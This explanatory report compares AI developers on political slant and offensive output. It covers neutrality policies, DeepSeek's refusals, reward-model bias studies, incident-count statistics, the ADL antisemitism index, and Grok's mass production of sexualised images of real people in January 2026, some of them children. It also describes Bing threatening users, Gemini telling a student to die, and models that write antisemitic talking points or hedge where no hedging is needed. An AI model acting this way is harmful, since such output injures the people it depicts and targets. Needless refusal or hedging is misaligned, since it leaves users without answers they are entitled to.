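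To measure whether its models follow the principle, OpenAI wrote example answers that met its standard of objectivity and developed grading rules from them. The test covers five kinds of bias, and OpenAI built it both to check its models and to train them. Outsiders can't examine the test in detail because, as Brookings complains, OpenAI said little about how it wrote the 500 questions and gave no way to reproduce the results.

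OpenAI's models don't always follow the rule. GPT-5.5 argued only for the left in most of its short answers to The Washington Post. The rule has probably only partly overcome habits that the models learned elsewhere. It is less likely to be for show, because OpenAI itself reported that emotionally charged liberal questions pull its models furthest from objectivity, and a company hiding a preference for the left would have little reason to publish that.

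Anthropic publishes more about its political choices. Since early 2024 it has used "character training", rewarding Claude for answers that better match a written list of traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could "identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Others are to respect traditional values and institutions alongside progressive views, and to avoid pushing people to challenge their own perspectives.

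The instructions for the app are more specific. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the November 9 system prompt for one of its chat models, tells Claude to treat a request for a persuasive text as a request for the best case that the position's defenders would make. Claude has to make that case even if it strongly disagrees, and then end with opposing views or disputed facts even if it agrees. It may keep its opinions on contested topics to itself. If asked who a politician is, Claude should describe the person's record without volunteering arguments for or against. If asked for a critique or a defence, it should give a full one and then put the other side's strongest arguments in a few sentences. It should treat all parties with the same effort and tone, and give answers that differ "only where the facts differ".

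These rules leave a lot to judgment. Claude may refuse to argue for "very extreme positions", and it should state settled facts plainly but give no verdict on what is "genuinely contested". Its answers to questions about climate change or election fraud therefore depend mostly on whether the claim counts as settled or contested. The prompt gives a few examples of extreme positions, such as endangering children, but its section on even-handedness doesn't list settled questions. Anthropic also notes that businesses using the API don't have to follow its standards and can configure Claude to reflect their own values.

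Anthropic says it began training its models for political neutrality in early 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office, which suggests that it did not start doing so to please his administration. *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating* (Roytburg, 2025) describes the later pressure on the company. The executive order against "woke AI" came in July 2025, and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of promoting liberal ideology. The article's first version misstated when and why the training began, and it now carries a correction.

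The pressure may still have affected later models. Brookings found that Claude Sonnet 4 regularly answered its quiz questions, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September 2025, refused far more often. Brookings infers that Anthropic had added safeguards. The timing is consistent with a reaction to the executive order, but also with a routine update by a company that had been working on political bias for more than a year.

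### Meta's comparison with Grok

Meta has stated its intent to change its models' political lean more openly than most companies. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left on debated political and social topics because of the text available on the internet. It said its goal was to remove this bias, and that Llama 4's lean was already comparable to Grok's.

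Meta compared how often Llama and Grok gave strongly slanted answers, which does not show which side either model took. Matching Grok would not have put Llama in the political centre either, since American readers saw a left-leaning slant in xAI's models too. Grok's anti-"woke" image may still have made it an attractive comparison for Meta, which conservatives distrusted.

Critics can point out that earlier in 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had apologised for "too many mistakes and too much censorship" while announcing looser rules for posts on its social networks. Brookings, which recounts the apology, mentions the fear that companies were courting the Trump administration. But when it tested mainstream chatbots, including Llama, it found that only Grok had moved meaningfully to the right. Meta's wish to change Llama's politics is documented, but not what it changed in training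 or whether it wanted balance or political favour.

### DeepSeek and the Chinese state

DeepSeek's products sometimes refuse questions about China or answer them with the same prewritten text, however they are worded. In *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse*, Chen (2025) analysed replies from six models to 300 political prompts about China, Taiwan, the United States, Russia and other countries. DeepSeek Chat answered only 12.7% of the prompts. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model of the same size, answered 99.3%, and the OpenAI and Anthropic models answered nearly all of them. Chen interprets the prewritten replies and refusals as self-censorship.

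The 12.7% refusal rate probably overstates the censorship, because Chen counted API errors as refusals and it would be strange for a Chinese censor to block so many questions about other countries. The comparison with R1 is more useful, because the two models are the same size and come from the same company but treated the same prompts very differently. The refusals therefore probably came from a filter or from training specific to DeepSeek Chat, rather than from gaps in what the company's models had learned.

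DeepSeek's restrictions on subjects such as Taiwan are unlikely to be accidental, given Chinese law. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public in China to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion of state power or undermines national unity. A developer that ignored these rules would risk its business. The law is poor evidence of what DeepSeek's staff believe, however, and nobody outside the company knows how DeepSeek applies the law or whether it restricts more than the law requires.

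The law also can't explain DeepSeek's answers on American politics. In the Post's test, its V4 Pro model usually argued only for the left, on subjects that have little to do with Chinese national unity. A company's slant can therefore be deliberate on some topics and apparently accidental on others.

### Choosing what neutral means

Training a model to be neutral is also deliberate tuning, since someone has to decide what a neutral answer looks like. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that no choice is free of politics. They argue that the ideal of neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance, that the moderate position between left and right is still political, and that silence helps whichever side is already stronger. There are also practical obstacles, because models learn from human text and human ratings, and their individual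 answers vary.

Part of the difficulty is that people use "neutrality" to mean several things. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) notes that the philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, and argued that no one could achieve all three at once. Aim neutrality means not trying to favour a side. Effect neutrality means that no side gains from the outcome, which Rawls thought impossible. If a chatbot comparing two candidates accurately reports that one has a conviction for fraud, the answer will hurt that candidate, even though the developer may not have wanted it to. A company can therefore honestly claim a neutral aim while its model fails a test of political lean.

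Fisher and colleagues respond that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and list eight ways to approximate it. Six of them concern how a single product answers. The table applies those six to the question "Should the government raise the minimum wage?"

| Approach | What the user gets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer | The user learns nothing |
| Avoidance | A related fact, such as the current minimum wage | Stating the current figure can look like approving of it |
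| Reasonable pluralism | The main arguments on each side | Someone must decide which views are reasonable, and weak ones gain credibility |
| Output transparency | A one-sided answer with a label saying so | The answer can persuade despite the label |
| Uniform neutrality | The same answer as every other user | Everyone may get the same slanted answer |
| Reflective neutrality | An answer that matches the user's own politics | The user's existing views get stronger |

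The other two standards are publishing a system's known biases and having many systems with different biases, so people can choose among them. By the last standard, the openly conservative Arya makes the market as a whole more neutral.

Some of these approaches contradict each other. Grok 3 agreed with both liberal and conservative users about abortion, which is reflective neutrality, but OpenAI's test would mark a model down for amplifying a user's slant. Gemini's refusals of quiz questions are neutral by the first row of the table, but OpenAI penalises refusing a political question without a good reason. A company's claim of neutrality therefore means little unless it specifies which kind it means.

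Fisher and colleagues also tested which approaches models used in early 2025. They decided in advance what the right behaviour was for each type of question, and the models' results depend heavily on those decisions. On matters of political opinion, they wanted several viewpoints or a labelled opinion. GPT-4o gave several viewpoints 99.3% of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so in about 21% of its answers and Llama 3.3 did so in about 8%. They wanted direct answers to questions based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet offered several viewpoints on 68.8% of them. They counted this as needless hedging, though they would have considered it fair on a question about abortion. The percentages are rough, because GPT-4o labelled all the answers, including its own, and a small human check found 75% agreement.

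### A slant that nobody planned

The main alternative to deliberate bias as an explanation is that models pick up a left-leaning slant from their training text and from the people who rate their answers. Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in training text, which supports training text as a source of the slant. The political positions in the four collections used in the main stages of training were also closely correlated (0.96 on average across eight policy issues), although the three model families had been chosen because their training text did not overlap. Any developer that trains on the open web is likely to start with a similar mix, whatever its owner's politics.

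Brookings says the largest share of training text comes from Reddit and Wikipedia, which conservatives regard as left-leaning. But in the datasets Ceron and colleagues studied, most of the text came from broad collections of web pages.

*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models gave their most left-libertarian answers in English, and more centrist or right-leaning ones in languages such as Turkish, Slovenian and Romanian, depending on the model. This variation may come from the text the model draws on in each language, since the company's intentions don't change when a user switches languages. The paper warns that differences in translation, or in how well a model handles each language, might account for some of it. It also suggests that models absorb a consensus among academics and experts that is closer to progressive positions on some issues.

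Raters' preferences are harder to study because the ratings are private. The best substitute is the reward model, a program that learns from people's ratings which answers they prefer and then scores new answers during post-training. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested three publicly available reward models on 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. If commercial reward models behave the same way, raters may be unintentionally moving chatbots to the left.

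In their second, more surprising experiment, they trained new reward models to tell true statements from false ones, using four sets of facts about science, well-known people and places, common misconceptions and everyday life. Political content made up less than 1% of three sets and about 2% of the fourth, and they removed what they found. They trained three sizes of model on each set, and 11 of the 12 models still preferred the left-leaning statements. The larger models usually leaned further left.

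It is tempting to conclude that the truth leans left, but the results by topic don't support this. The researchers' statistical model gives an overall preference and an adjustment for each topic, which we can add:

preference on a topic = overall preference + adjustment for the topic

Negative numbers indicate a preference for the left. The models trained on facts had an overall preference of −0.050. On labour unions, their preference was −0.050 − 0.182 = −0.232, clearly favouring the left. On the death penalty it was −0.050 + 0.201 = +0.151, and on taxation −0.050 + 0.081 = +0.031, both favouring the right. If truth were generally linked to left-wing politics, the preference would not reverse on the death penalty, which is mainly a dispute about values.

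The cause is still unclear. Fulay and colleagues checked whether false statements and right-leaning ones shared a style, such as more negative words, and found that this could explain the result for only one of the four sets. They suspect that some topic effects come from what the models had already learned. This is plausible because they started from Pythia models, whose training text had the most left-leaning mix of the four main collections in Ceron and colleagues' study. Training on facts may have strengthened associations that were already there. Another possible cause is that a different language model wrote all the political statements and may have phrased the left-wing ones more naturally.

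*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) makes the strongest claim in its title. If "inevitable" means that no developer can avoid a left lean, later results contradict it. Arya came out conservative in the Brookings quizzes, and Gemini nearly always gave both sides in the Post's test. A left lean looks like the usual starting point, which a company can change. A company that has known about the lean for years and leaves it alone is also making a choice, though a weaker one than writing an instruction.

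### Whether models take after their makers

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) argue the opposite in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures rather than answer political questions, using plain prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden" in up to six languages. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked how positive or negative the writer seemed about the figure. They averaged these ratings over groups of figures, such as environmentalists or nationalists, to build an ideological profile of each model.

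The differences between countries were large. American models working in English were much more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models working in Chinese were. The Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Among American models, Google's Gemini was more favourable to people associated with equality and sustainability, while Grok was more favourable to people associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance.

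The contrast between Google and xAI fits the title, but the other American results fit it badly. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic resembled Grok, and Meta's resembled Gemini. That grouping would be hard to guess from the public politics of the companies' leaders. Gemini has also had one of the weakest slants in most tests since then, which would be surprising if a lasting corporate ideology had shaped it, although those tests used other methods. Buyl and colleagues say they did not try to identify causes, because they knew too little about how companies had built the models. They found a resemblance between models and the places they come from, which is somewhat less than the title claims.

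In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tried to find the stage at which such differences arise by comparing seven small models before and after post-training. They described conflicts between two countries, such as a military aircraft entering another state's airspace and being shot down, and made the model choose which side had acted more justifiably. Every country appeared in both roles. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was neutral about China before post-training but favoured it by odds of about 18 to 1 afterwards.

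Post-training moved six of the seven models in the direction the researchers expected from where their makers are based. All three Western models became less favourable to China, and three of the four Chinese models became more favourable. This is suggestive but not conclusive, since seven coin tosses would split at least that unevenly one time in eight. A test that also accounted for the size of the shifts gave stronger evidence. But only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China, and the researchers did not test DeepSeek. They also concede that their method may have missed preferences the models had before post-training.

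Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3 took the same political sides before and after post-training. That doesn't necessarily contradict the finding above, because the two studies covered different topics. A model could learn its views on welfare and the environment from web text, and which countries to favor from post-training. Older evidence on left-right views is also mixed. Fulay and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Santurkar and colleagues that models began further to the right and moved left during later training.

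A slant that enters during post-training does not prove that anyone ordered it. Reviewers in Hangzhou and California might favour their own country without being told to, and a developer could also deliberately introduce a slant earlier through its choice of training text. To tell whether a slant in the ratings came from the reviewers or the company, outsiders would need to compare the ratings with the guidelines reviewers receive.

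## Counting offensive incidents and comparing their rates

Researchers can compare political lean by putting the same questions to every company's model. Offensive outputs mostly come to light by chance, when a user posts a screenshot or a victim complains, so the public gets a list of scandals. Grok's list is long and includes the posts about "white genocide" in May 2025, the praise of Hitler that July and many sexualised images around New Year 2026. The list alone can't show that xAI's models produce offensive outputs more often than other companies' models, because it leaves out how much people used each product and how many failures nobody reported.

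### From a list to a rate

The number of incidents on record is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = true rate × exposure × chance of being noticed and reported

The true rate is the number of offensive outputs per unit of exposure, such as a conversation, reply or image. Suppose a chatbot produces an offensive output once in a million conversations, has 50 million conversations a month, and one case in ten reaches a registry. The registry's expected count for it is 0.000001 × 50,000,000 × 0.1, or 5 a month. A competitor's chatbot with ten times the rate would have the same expected count if it had a tenth of the conversations.

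To compare two developers, A and B, we can rearrange the formula:

rate A ÷ rate B = (incidents A ÷ incidents B) × (exposure B ÷ exposure A) × (chance B ÷ chance A)

News stories usually supply only the first of the three ratios.

Exposure varies widely, and few developers publish a figure comparable to ChatGPT's weekly message count. The choice of unit also matters, because a count of replies treats a reply in a private chat, which has one reader, the same as a reply under a popular post on X, which may have thousands. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes borrowing from epidemiology by finding a stand-in for exposure, correcting for the delay between an event and its report, and using Google search trends to separate a real rise in risk from a rise in public attention.

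The chance of being noticed probably differs even more. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a funnel with four stages. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it and report it, and then a registry has to pick up the report. Biases at the four stages multiply. If we assume, with invented figures, that cases involving public bots have an 80% chance of passing each stage and cases in private chats have a 40% chance, 41% of the public cases reach the registry but only 2.6% of the private ones, a sixteenfold difference. The paper's own example of a case that is very likely to get through is a shocking reply from an American chatbot that goes viral and forces the company to make a statement. Grok's July 2025 posts fit that description closely.

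Grok is unusually visible because of how people use it on X. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, collected 50,000 posts that mentioned the bot and found that 95.3% were replies to other posts. In 97.5% of those replies, the person who called on Grok had not written the original post. As a result, an offensive answer often reaches someone who did not ask for it and has a reason to complain. In a private chat, normally only the person who wrote the prompt sees the output, and they may have wanted it.

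Press attention to Elon Musk probably raises the count further, though by an unknown amount. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the media favour surprising or controversial incidents, and that incident data usually reflect reporting habits more than how often incidents occur. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), public interest in AI also inflates the number of reports, but coverage of individual failures may fall as the technology becomes routine. A developer's count from 2023 is therefore not comparable with a competitor's from 2026.

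Developers could fill many of these gaps but have little reason to. Documenting harm can expose a company to lawsuits, according to the AI Incident Database, a public registry. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the companies' US securities filings and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them in those filings. OpenAI has estimated how often ChatGPT's answers show political bias, so a developer could probably publish a similar rate for hateful or sexually abusive output, although outsiders would have to trust the company's grader.

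### Four incidents against one

If developer A has four recorded incidents and developer B has one, the difference is weak evidence that their true rates differ. If their true rates, exposure and chances of detection are all equal, each incident is as likely to belong to A as to B, like the toss of a fair coin. Five tosses have 2⁵ = 32 equally likely sequences. A has all five incidents in one sequence and exactly four in five others, so the chance that A has at least four is 6/32, or about 19%. The chance that either developer has at least four is twice that, about 38%, which is the relevant figure for a critic who would have been just as ready to condemn B if the numbers were reversed.

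Now suppose that B has ten times A's exposure. If the true rates are equal, each incident has only a 1 in 11 chance of belonging to A, and the probability that A has at least four is:

5 × (1/11)⁴ × (10/11) + (1/11)⁵ = 51/161,051, or about 0.03%

A longer record would help distinguish a real difference in rates from chance. A split of 16 incidents to 4 has the same proportions as 4 to 1, but if both products had equal exposure and the same underlying rate, the probability that A's product would have at least 16 of the 20 incidents is only 0.6%. Chance is therefore a very poor explanation for the 16 to 4 split, and A's product probably has the higher rate.

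The calculation assumes that both companies' incidents are equally likely to be detected. If A's bot posts in public and its failures are ten times as likely to be detected as B's, the two differences cancel and the probability returns to 19%. If they are a hundred times as likely to be detected, the best estimate of the ratio of true rates is 4 × 10 ÷ 100 = 0.4, which would mean that B's chatbot fails more often.

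The other assumption is that incidents are independent, but they tend to cluster. One faulty update can cause dozens of offensive posts, and after the first headline, users try to reproduce the behavior and reporters look for more examples. If A's four incidents all came from one update, each company has had a single failure. Even if B has ten times the exposure, there is then a 17% chance that A would have at least one of the two failures, which is no longer striking.

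### What the registries count

The AI Incident Database relies on human editors, who work mostly from news reports in English. It recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as a specific event in which AI contributed to an alleged harm or near miss. Editors add later articles, lawsuits and official findings about the same event to the existing record. A single record can therefore cover one insult or a million images, which matters for any comparison of companies. Editors may, however, open separate records for parts of an episode that are worth finding on their own.

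Editors don't automatically count an offensive reply as an incident. They look for a consequence, such as psychological injury or repeated harmful interaction, and normally leave out failures that occurred only in tests. Atherton and McGregor warn that each company's count depends on how editors have tagged the records and can change when someone cleans up old ones. Coverage also depends on where editors look. For part of 2026, an AI Incident Database editor (2026) searched news sources in the Balkans and southeastern Europe for cases that the database had missed.

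The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a mostly automated monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then pick out the events that involve actual harm (incidents) or potential harm (hazards), summarise them and merge similar ones. The system adds articles to an event for four days. Later articles are likely to become a separate event, so a scandal that stays in the news for months can generate several entries. By autumn 2026 the monitor held about 17,991 incidents and hazards.

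The two registries can treat the same news differently. The OECD monitor's entry *ADL Finds xAI's Grok Chatbot Fails to Detect and Counters Antisemitism* covers a test by the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that fights antisemitism. The monitor classifies this as an incident because the coverage also mentioned real harms. A test result alone would normally not count as an incident under the AI Incident Database's rules.

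Published counts by developer disagree about who comes first:

- *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counted the companies that had deployed the systems in the AI Incident Database. Tesla led with 39 incidents, followed by Facebook with 36.
- The MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* counts developers instead. Among incidents involving the ten most frequently reported developers, OpenAI accounted for 14% and Meta for 10%. The developer was unknown in almost half of all incidents.
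- Allmendinger and colleagues merged three registries into 9,001 incidents. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had the most and OpenAI the second most. Among companies that don't file with the US securities regulator, Anthropic ranked above X.

None of these is a count of offensive output. Tesla's incidents include car crashes, and Alphabet's include a change to Google's search results that cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. The AI Incident Database's *OpenAI* page lists invented court cases, malware and identity fraud alongside biased images. Anthropic's position above X is therefore not evidence that Claude produces more hateful output than Grok.

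A better count could be made from the data released by Allmendinger and colleagues, which label each incident by type of risk, including toxic content, and by the organisations involved. Someone could select the toxic cases, read them and tally them by developer. A Claude model did most of the labelling, which is a concern for a ranking that includes its developer, Anthropic, but its labels agreed closely with a human coder's on 100 incidents, with a kappa of 0.92. The tally would still need to be divided by exposure, and it would still be biased towards public and newsworthy cases. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 child-related incidents, also says that such counts should be read as reported incidents, since one product can generate many of them.

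### The Grok images of January 2026

In August 2025 xAI gave Grok a "Spicy" mode for adult content, according to TechSpot. In late December, users of X began asking Grok to alter photographs that other people had posted, usually of women and sometimes of children, by removing the subjects' clothes, putting them in bikinis or changing their pose. Grok published the altered images as replies.

Use of Grok rose sharply on December 31, after Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported for The New York Times that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to January 8, about fourteen times the 311,762 it had posted in the nine days before.

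Because the images were public, outsiders could sample them and estimate a rate, which is seldom possible with a chatbot. Three groups did so:

| Analysis | Period sampled | Images examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | December 25 to January 1 | 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | January 1 to 7 | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
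| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29 to January 8 | 20,000 | Sexualised images of women, men or children | 65% |

Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether those images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They applied 41% to the 4.4 million images to get their estimate of 1.8 million. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, found 12,995 sexualised images in a random sample, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. It scaled this up to about 4.6 million images and estimated that 3 million were sexualised, or roughly 190 a minute, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

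Most of the gap between 1.8 and 3 million probably comes from different definitions, since the Times counted only women and aimed to be conservative. Sampling error is tiny for a share of 65% in a sample of 20,000, but it matters more for the centre's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children, which is based on 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and misjudged ages could widen it. Bouchaud had Google's Gemini estimate ages and found that 2% of the images showed someone who looked 18 or younger. A manual check of those images found 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire, some of them very young.

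The totals do not show how many people were victims, because the centre's definition included anyone in underwear or swimwear. Musk's picture of himself would count, as would edits people requested of their own photos. But Bouchaud also documented clear abuse. Teenagers had posted photos of themselves with harmless requests, such as to appear as a ballerina. Strangers then asked Grok to sexualise the pictures or add an SS uniform, and it complied. The same sample contained Nazi symbols and ISIS propaganda. Futurism lists a later trend of putting women in swastika bikinis, with a Holocaust survivor among the targets.

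A sexualised share of 41% to 65% is very high, and Grok's large number of users can't explain it, because the calculation divides by the number of images. But the share also depends on what people requested. An image generator whose users rarely ask it to undress strangers will have a low share even if it would always comply. The estimates therefore measure what Grok did on X that week, but they don't measure how another company's model would have handled the same requests.

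### How X, xAI and governments responded

By January 3, Grok's account had posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them" (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). Because the post came from the chatbot's account, a person at the company may not have written it. An X spokesperson put the responsibility on users, telling reporters that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

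On January 8, X limited Grok's image generation to paying users. This greatly reduced the number of images, but Futurism notes that they could still use it to undress people in images. About a week later, X announced that nobody could ask Grok for images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that it then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such material was still on the platform.

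Governments reacted within days, *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) reported on January 6. Britain, France, India, Malaysia, Australia, Brazil and the United States were among the countries that opened investigations. In the autumn, Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, published an update on the British investigation in *Monitoring X's response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026). *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) reports that Ofcom remained concerned about how X handled illegal hate and terrorist posts. That is a separate complaint about moderation and shouldn't be added to Grok's total. Under British law, Ofcom can fine an online service up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

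The evidence that the company knowingly accepted a risk is stronger here than for the posts of July 2025. Grok's account had acknowledged the problem by January 3, and many people were complaining, yet the tool stayed open to everyone for five more days and to subscribers after that. X could have switched it off completely, as xAI did with Grok's text replies within a day in July and Google did with Gemini's pictures of people in 2024. None of this shows that anyone wanted sexualised images of children, which X said it did not tolerate.

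### Offensive outputs at other developers

The best-known early case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016. Users taught it to repeat racist and antisemitic remarks, and Microsoft withdrew it after about 16 hours and apologised. Like Grok, Tay answered strangers in public, so anyone could provoke it and see its replies. The AI Incident Database includes a similar case from South Korea, in which the chatbot Luda made offensive remarks about minorities.

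The registry's OpenAI page also lists incidents involving the company's early models: GPT-3 associated Muslims with violence, DALL-E 2 produced images with racial and gender bias, and players of a game built by another company, Latitude, got GPT-3 to write sexual material involving children. OpenAI's total is higher if a count assigns cases like the last one to the company that made the model rather than the company that ran the product, and it then grows whenever a customer's careless product causes an incident.

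Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, raises the same problem. In February 2023, users reported that it had threatened them, in some cases with death. The registry lists Microsoft as both developer and deployer, and OpenAI among the parties harmed. Within days, Microsoft limited the length of conversations.

Google's best-known case of abusive text is from November 2024, when Gemini told a student to die. Allmendinger and colleagues use it as one of their main examples. It was a single reply in a private conversation, and it became public only because the student shared it. The number of similar replies that went unreported is unknown.

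Other companies' AI services have also been used to make sexual images of real people. In a case that the database dates to December 2024, a criminal network called Storm-2139 allegedly used stolen credentials and custom tools to bypass the safeguards on such services and make intimate images of celebrities without their consent. Microsoft took legal action and disrupted the operation. The output was comparable to some of Grok's, but X users could get such images just by replying to a post, without stolen credentials or custom tools.

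The other developers' more recent records are harder to classify. The registry includes a Meta persona called "Big sis Billie", but flirting with users is a different problem from hate. Lawyers for victims' families allege that the man accused of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University had discussed mass shootings with ChatGPT beforehand, and OpenAI denies responsibility. That allegation is far more serious than a rude reply, but it concerns possible help with violence and a failure to raise the alarm, so it doesn't belong in a count of offensive output. Excluding such cases makes OpenAI look better here than it would in a comparison of all serious harms.

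### Severity, duration and correction

Counting incidents gives one cruel sentence the same weight as a million offensive images, so a comparison also has to consider how severe each incident was, how long it lasted and how the company responded.

| Episode | Output | Audience | Duration | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Racist and antisemitic posts | Public | About 16 hours | Microsoft withdrew the bot |
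| Bing, 2023 | Threats against users | Private chats that users shared | Days | Microsoft limited conversation length |
| Gemini, 2024 | Telling a student to die | One person | One reply | Google said it had acted to prevent repeats |
| Grok, July 2025 | Praise of Hitler and violent sexual posts | Public | 16 hours | xAI switched off text replies |
| Grok, from December 2025 | An estimated 1.8 to 3 million sexualised images, some of children | Public | Eight days from the surge to the first limit | Paid access first, then a ban on revealing clothing that left out the app |

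Of the five incidents, the image episode had the most outputs and the slowest company response. It is also among the most severe, because the images included children and many of the people shown had never used Grok. xAI responded about as quickly in July 2025 as Microsoft did with Tay, so inexperience does not explain its slower response to the image episode.

The severity of an incident doesn't always depend on the number of outputs. Gemini's single message could have been more dangerous to a suicidal reader than a thousand swimsuit pictures, yet it would be lost in an average over all conversations. Duration is also harder to establish for private products. The Tay and Grok incidents have known start and end times because the posts had public timestamps, while a fault in a private chatbot can last for months before a user complains.

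## Controlled tests of hateful and extremist output

The share of sexualised images that Grok made in January 2026 depended on what X users asked for. In a controlled test, researchers choose the prompts and send each one to every company's model the same number of times. Because they know the total number of answers, they can calculate a failure rate, which most incident counts don't allow. They also read every answer or have a model grade it, so they count failures that nobody complained about or shared online.

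A test can't show how often real users send such prompts. If a model fails only on hostile messages, its rate in use is:

offensive outputs per message = share of messages that are hostile × failure rate on hostile messages

A model that does better on a test can still produce more offensive outputs in use if its users send more hostile prompts. Suppose Model A fails on 40% of a test's hostile prompts and Model B on 10%, and both fail at the same rates in use. If one in 100,000 messages to A is hostile, A produces 4 offensive outputs per million messages. If one in 10,000 messages to B is hostile, B produces 10 per million. A test may also miss a fault that affects only one product, such as the retired instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's posts on X in July 2025.

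### The Anti-Defamation League's AI Index

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL) published an AI Index in January 2026 that covers the same six developers as the earlier sections. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) describes more than 25,000 chats held between August and October 2025, about 4,181 with each model. The prompts covered 37 topics in three categories. The "anti-Jewish" category covers Holocaust denial and classic tropes, such as the claim that Jews control finance. The "anti-Zionist" category covers what ADL regards as antisemitism aimed at Zionists or Zionism, and the "extremist" category covers narratives and conspiracy theories from extremist movements across the political spectrum.

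Researchers presented this material in five formats: survey questions, open-ended prompts, multi-step conversations, documents to summarise and images to interpret. With three categories of material, this made 15 tests. Human and AI graders assessed the answers. The scores below come from JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem*. The model versions come from Gizmodo's *The CEO of the ADL Said Elon Musk Is the ‘Henry Ford’*, which gives no version for Grok.

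| Model | Developer | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 80 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 57 |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 | Google | 49 |
| Llama 4 | Meta | 31 |
| Grok | xAI | 21 |

If each chat were scored as pass or fail, 4,181 chats would give a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way. The real margin is probably wider because many chats covered the same topics. DeepSeek and Gemini are therefore tied, but chance can't explain the 59-point gap between Claude and Grok.

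Daniel Kelley, who runs ADL's technology centre, told JNS that one test asked models to summarise an article denying the Holocaust and provide talking points supporting it. Models scored higher if they refused and explained why, and lower if they complied. Another test showed models a magazine cover blaming Zionists for the September 11 attacks and asked for talking points supporting the claim, which many models wrote. Claude tended to reply that such statements "contain antisemitic conspiracy theories and historically inaccurate claims", according to Jewish Insider's *ADL rates Anthropic’s Claude best AI model at detecting antisemitism*.

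Grok's results depended heavily on the format. On survey questions it got full marks for anti-Jewish bias and nearly full marks for anti-Zionist bias, but Gizmodo reports that it did much worse on more open-ended tasks and scored zero on five of the 15 tests. If the overall score of 21 is a plain average of the 15 tests, the two survey tests contributed about 200 of Grok's 315 points, and it averaged about 9 on the other 13. Grok could apparently identify an antisemitic claim when a tester asked about it directly, but often went along with one when it was part of a task.

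All six models had some of this weakness. They did best on survey questions and worst on document summaries, and they handled extremist material worse than classic anti-Jewish tropes. Kelley suspects that companies focus more on catastrophic dangers, such as help with chemical weapons, than on the particular features of extremist movements. In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) found similar unevenness when they put scripted questions about nine conspiracy theories to seven chatbot set-ups in November 2024. Safeguards were strongest when an answer might look racist or the topic was a national trauma such as September 11.

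### What a score of 21 means

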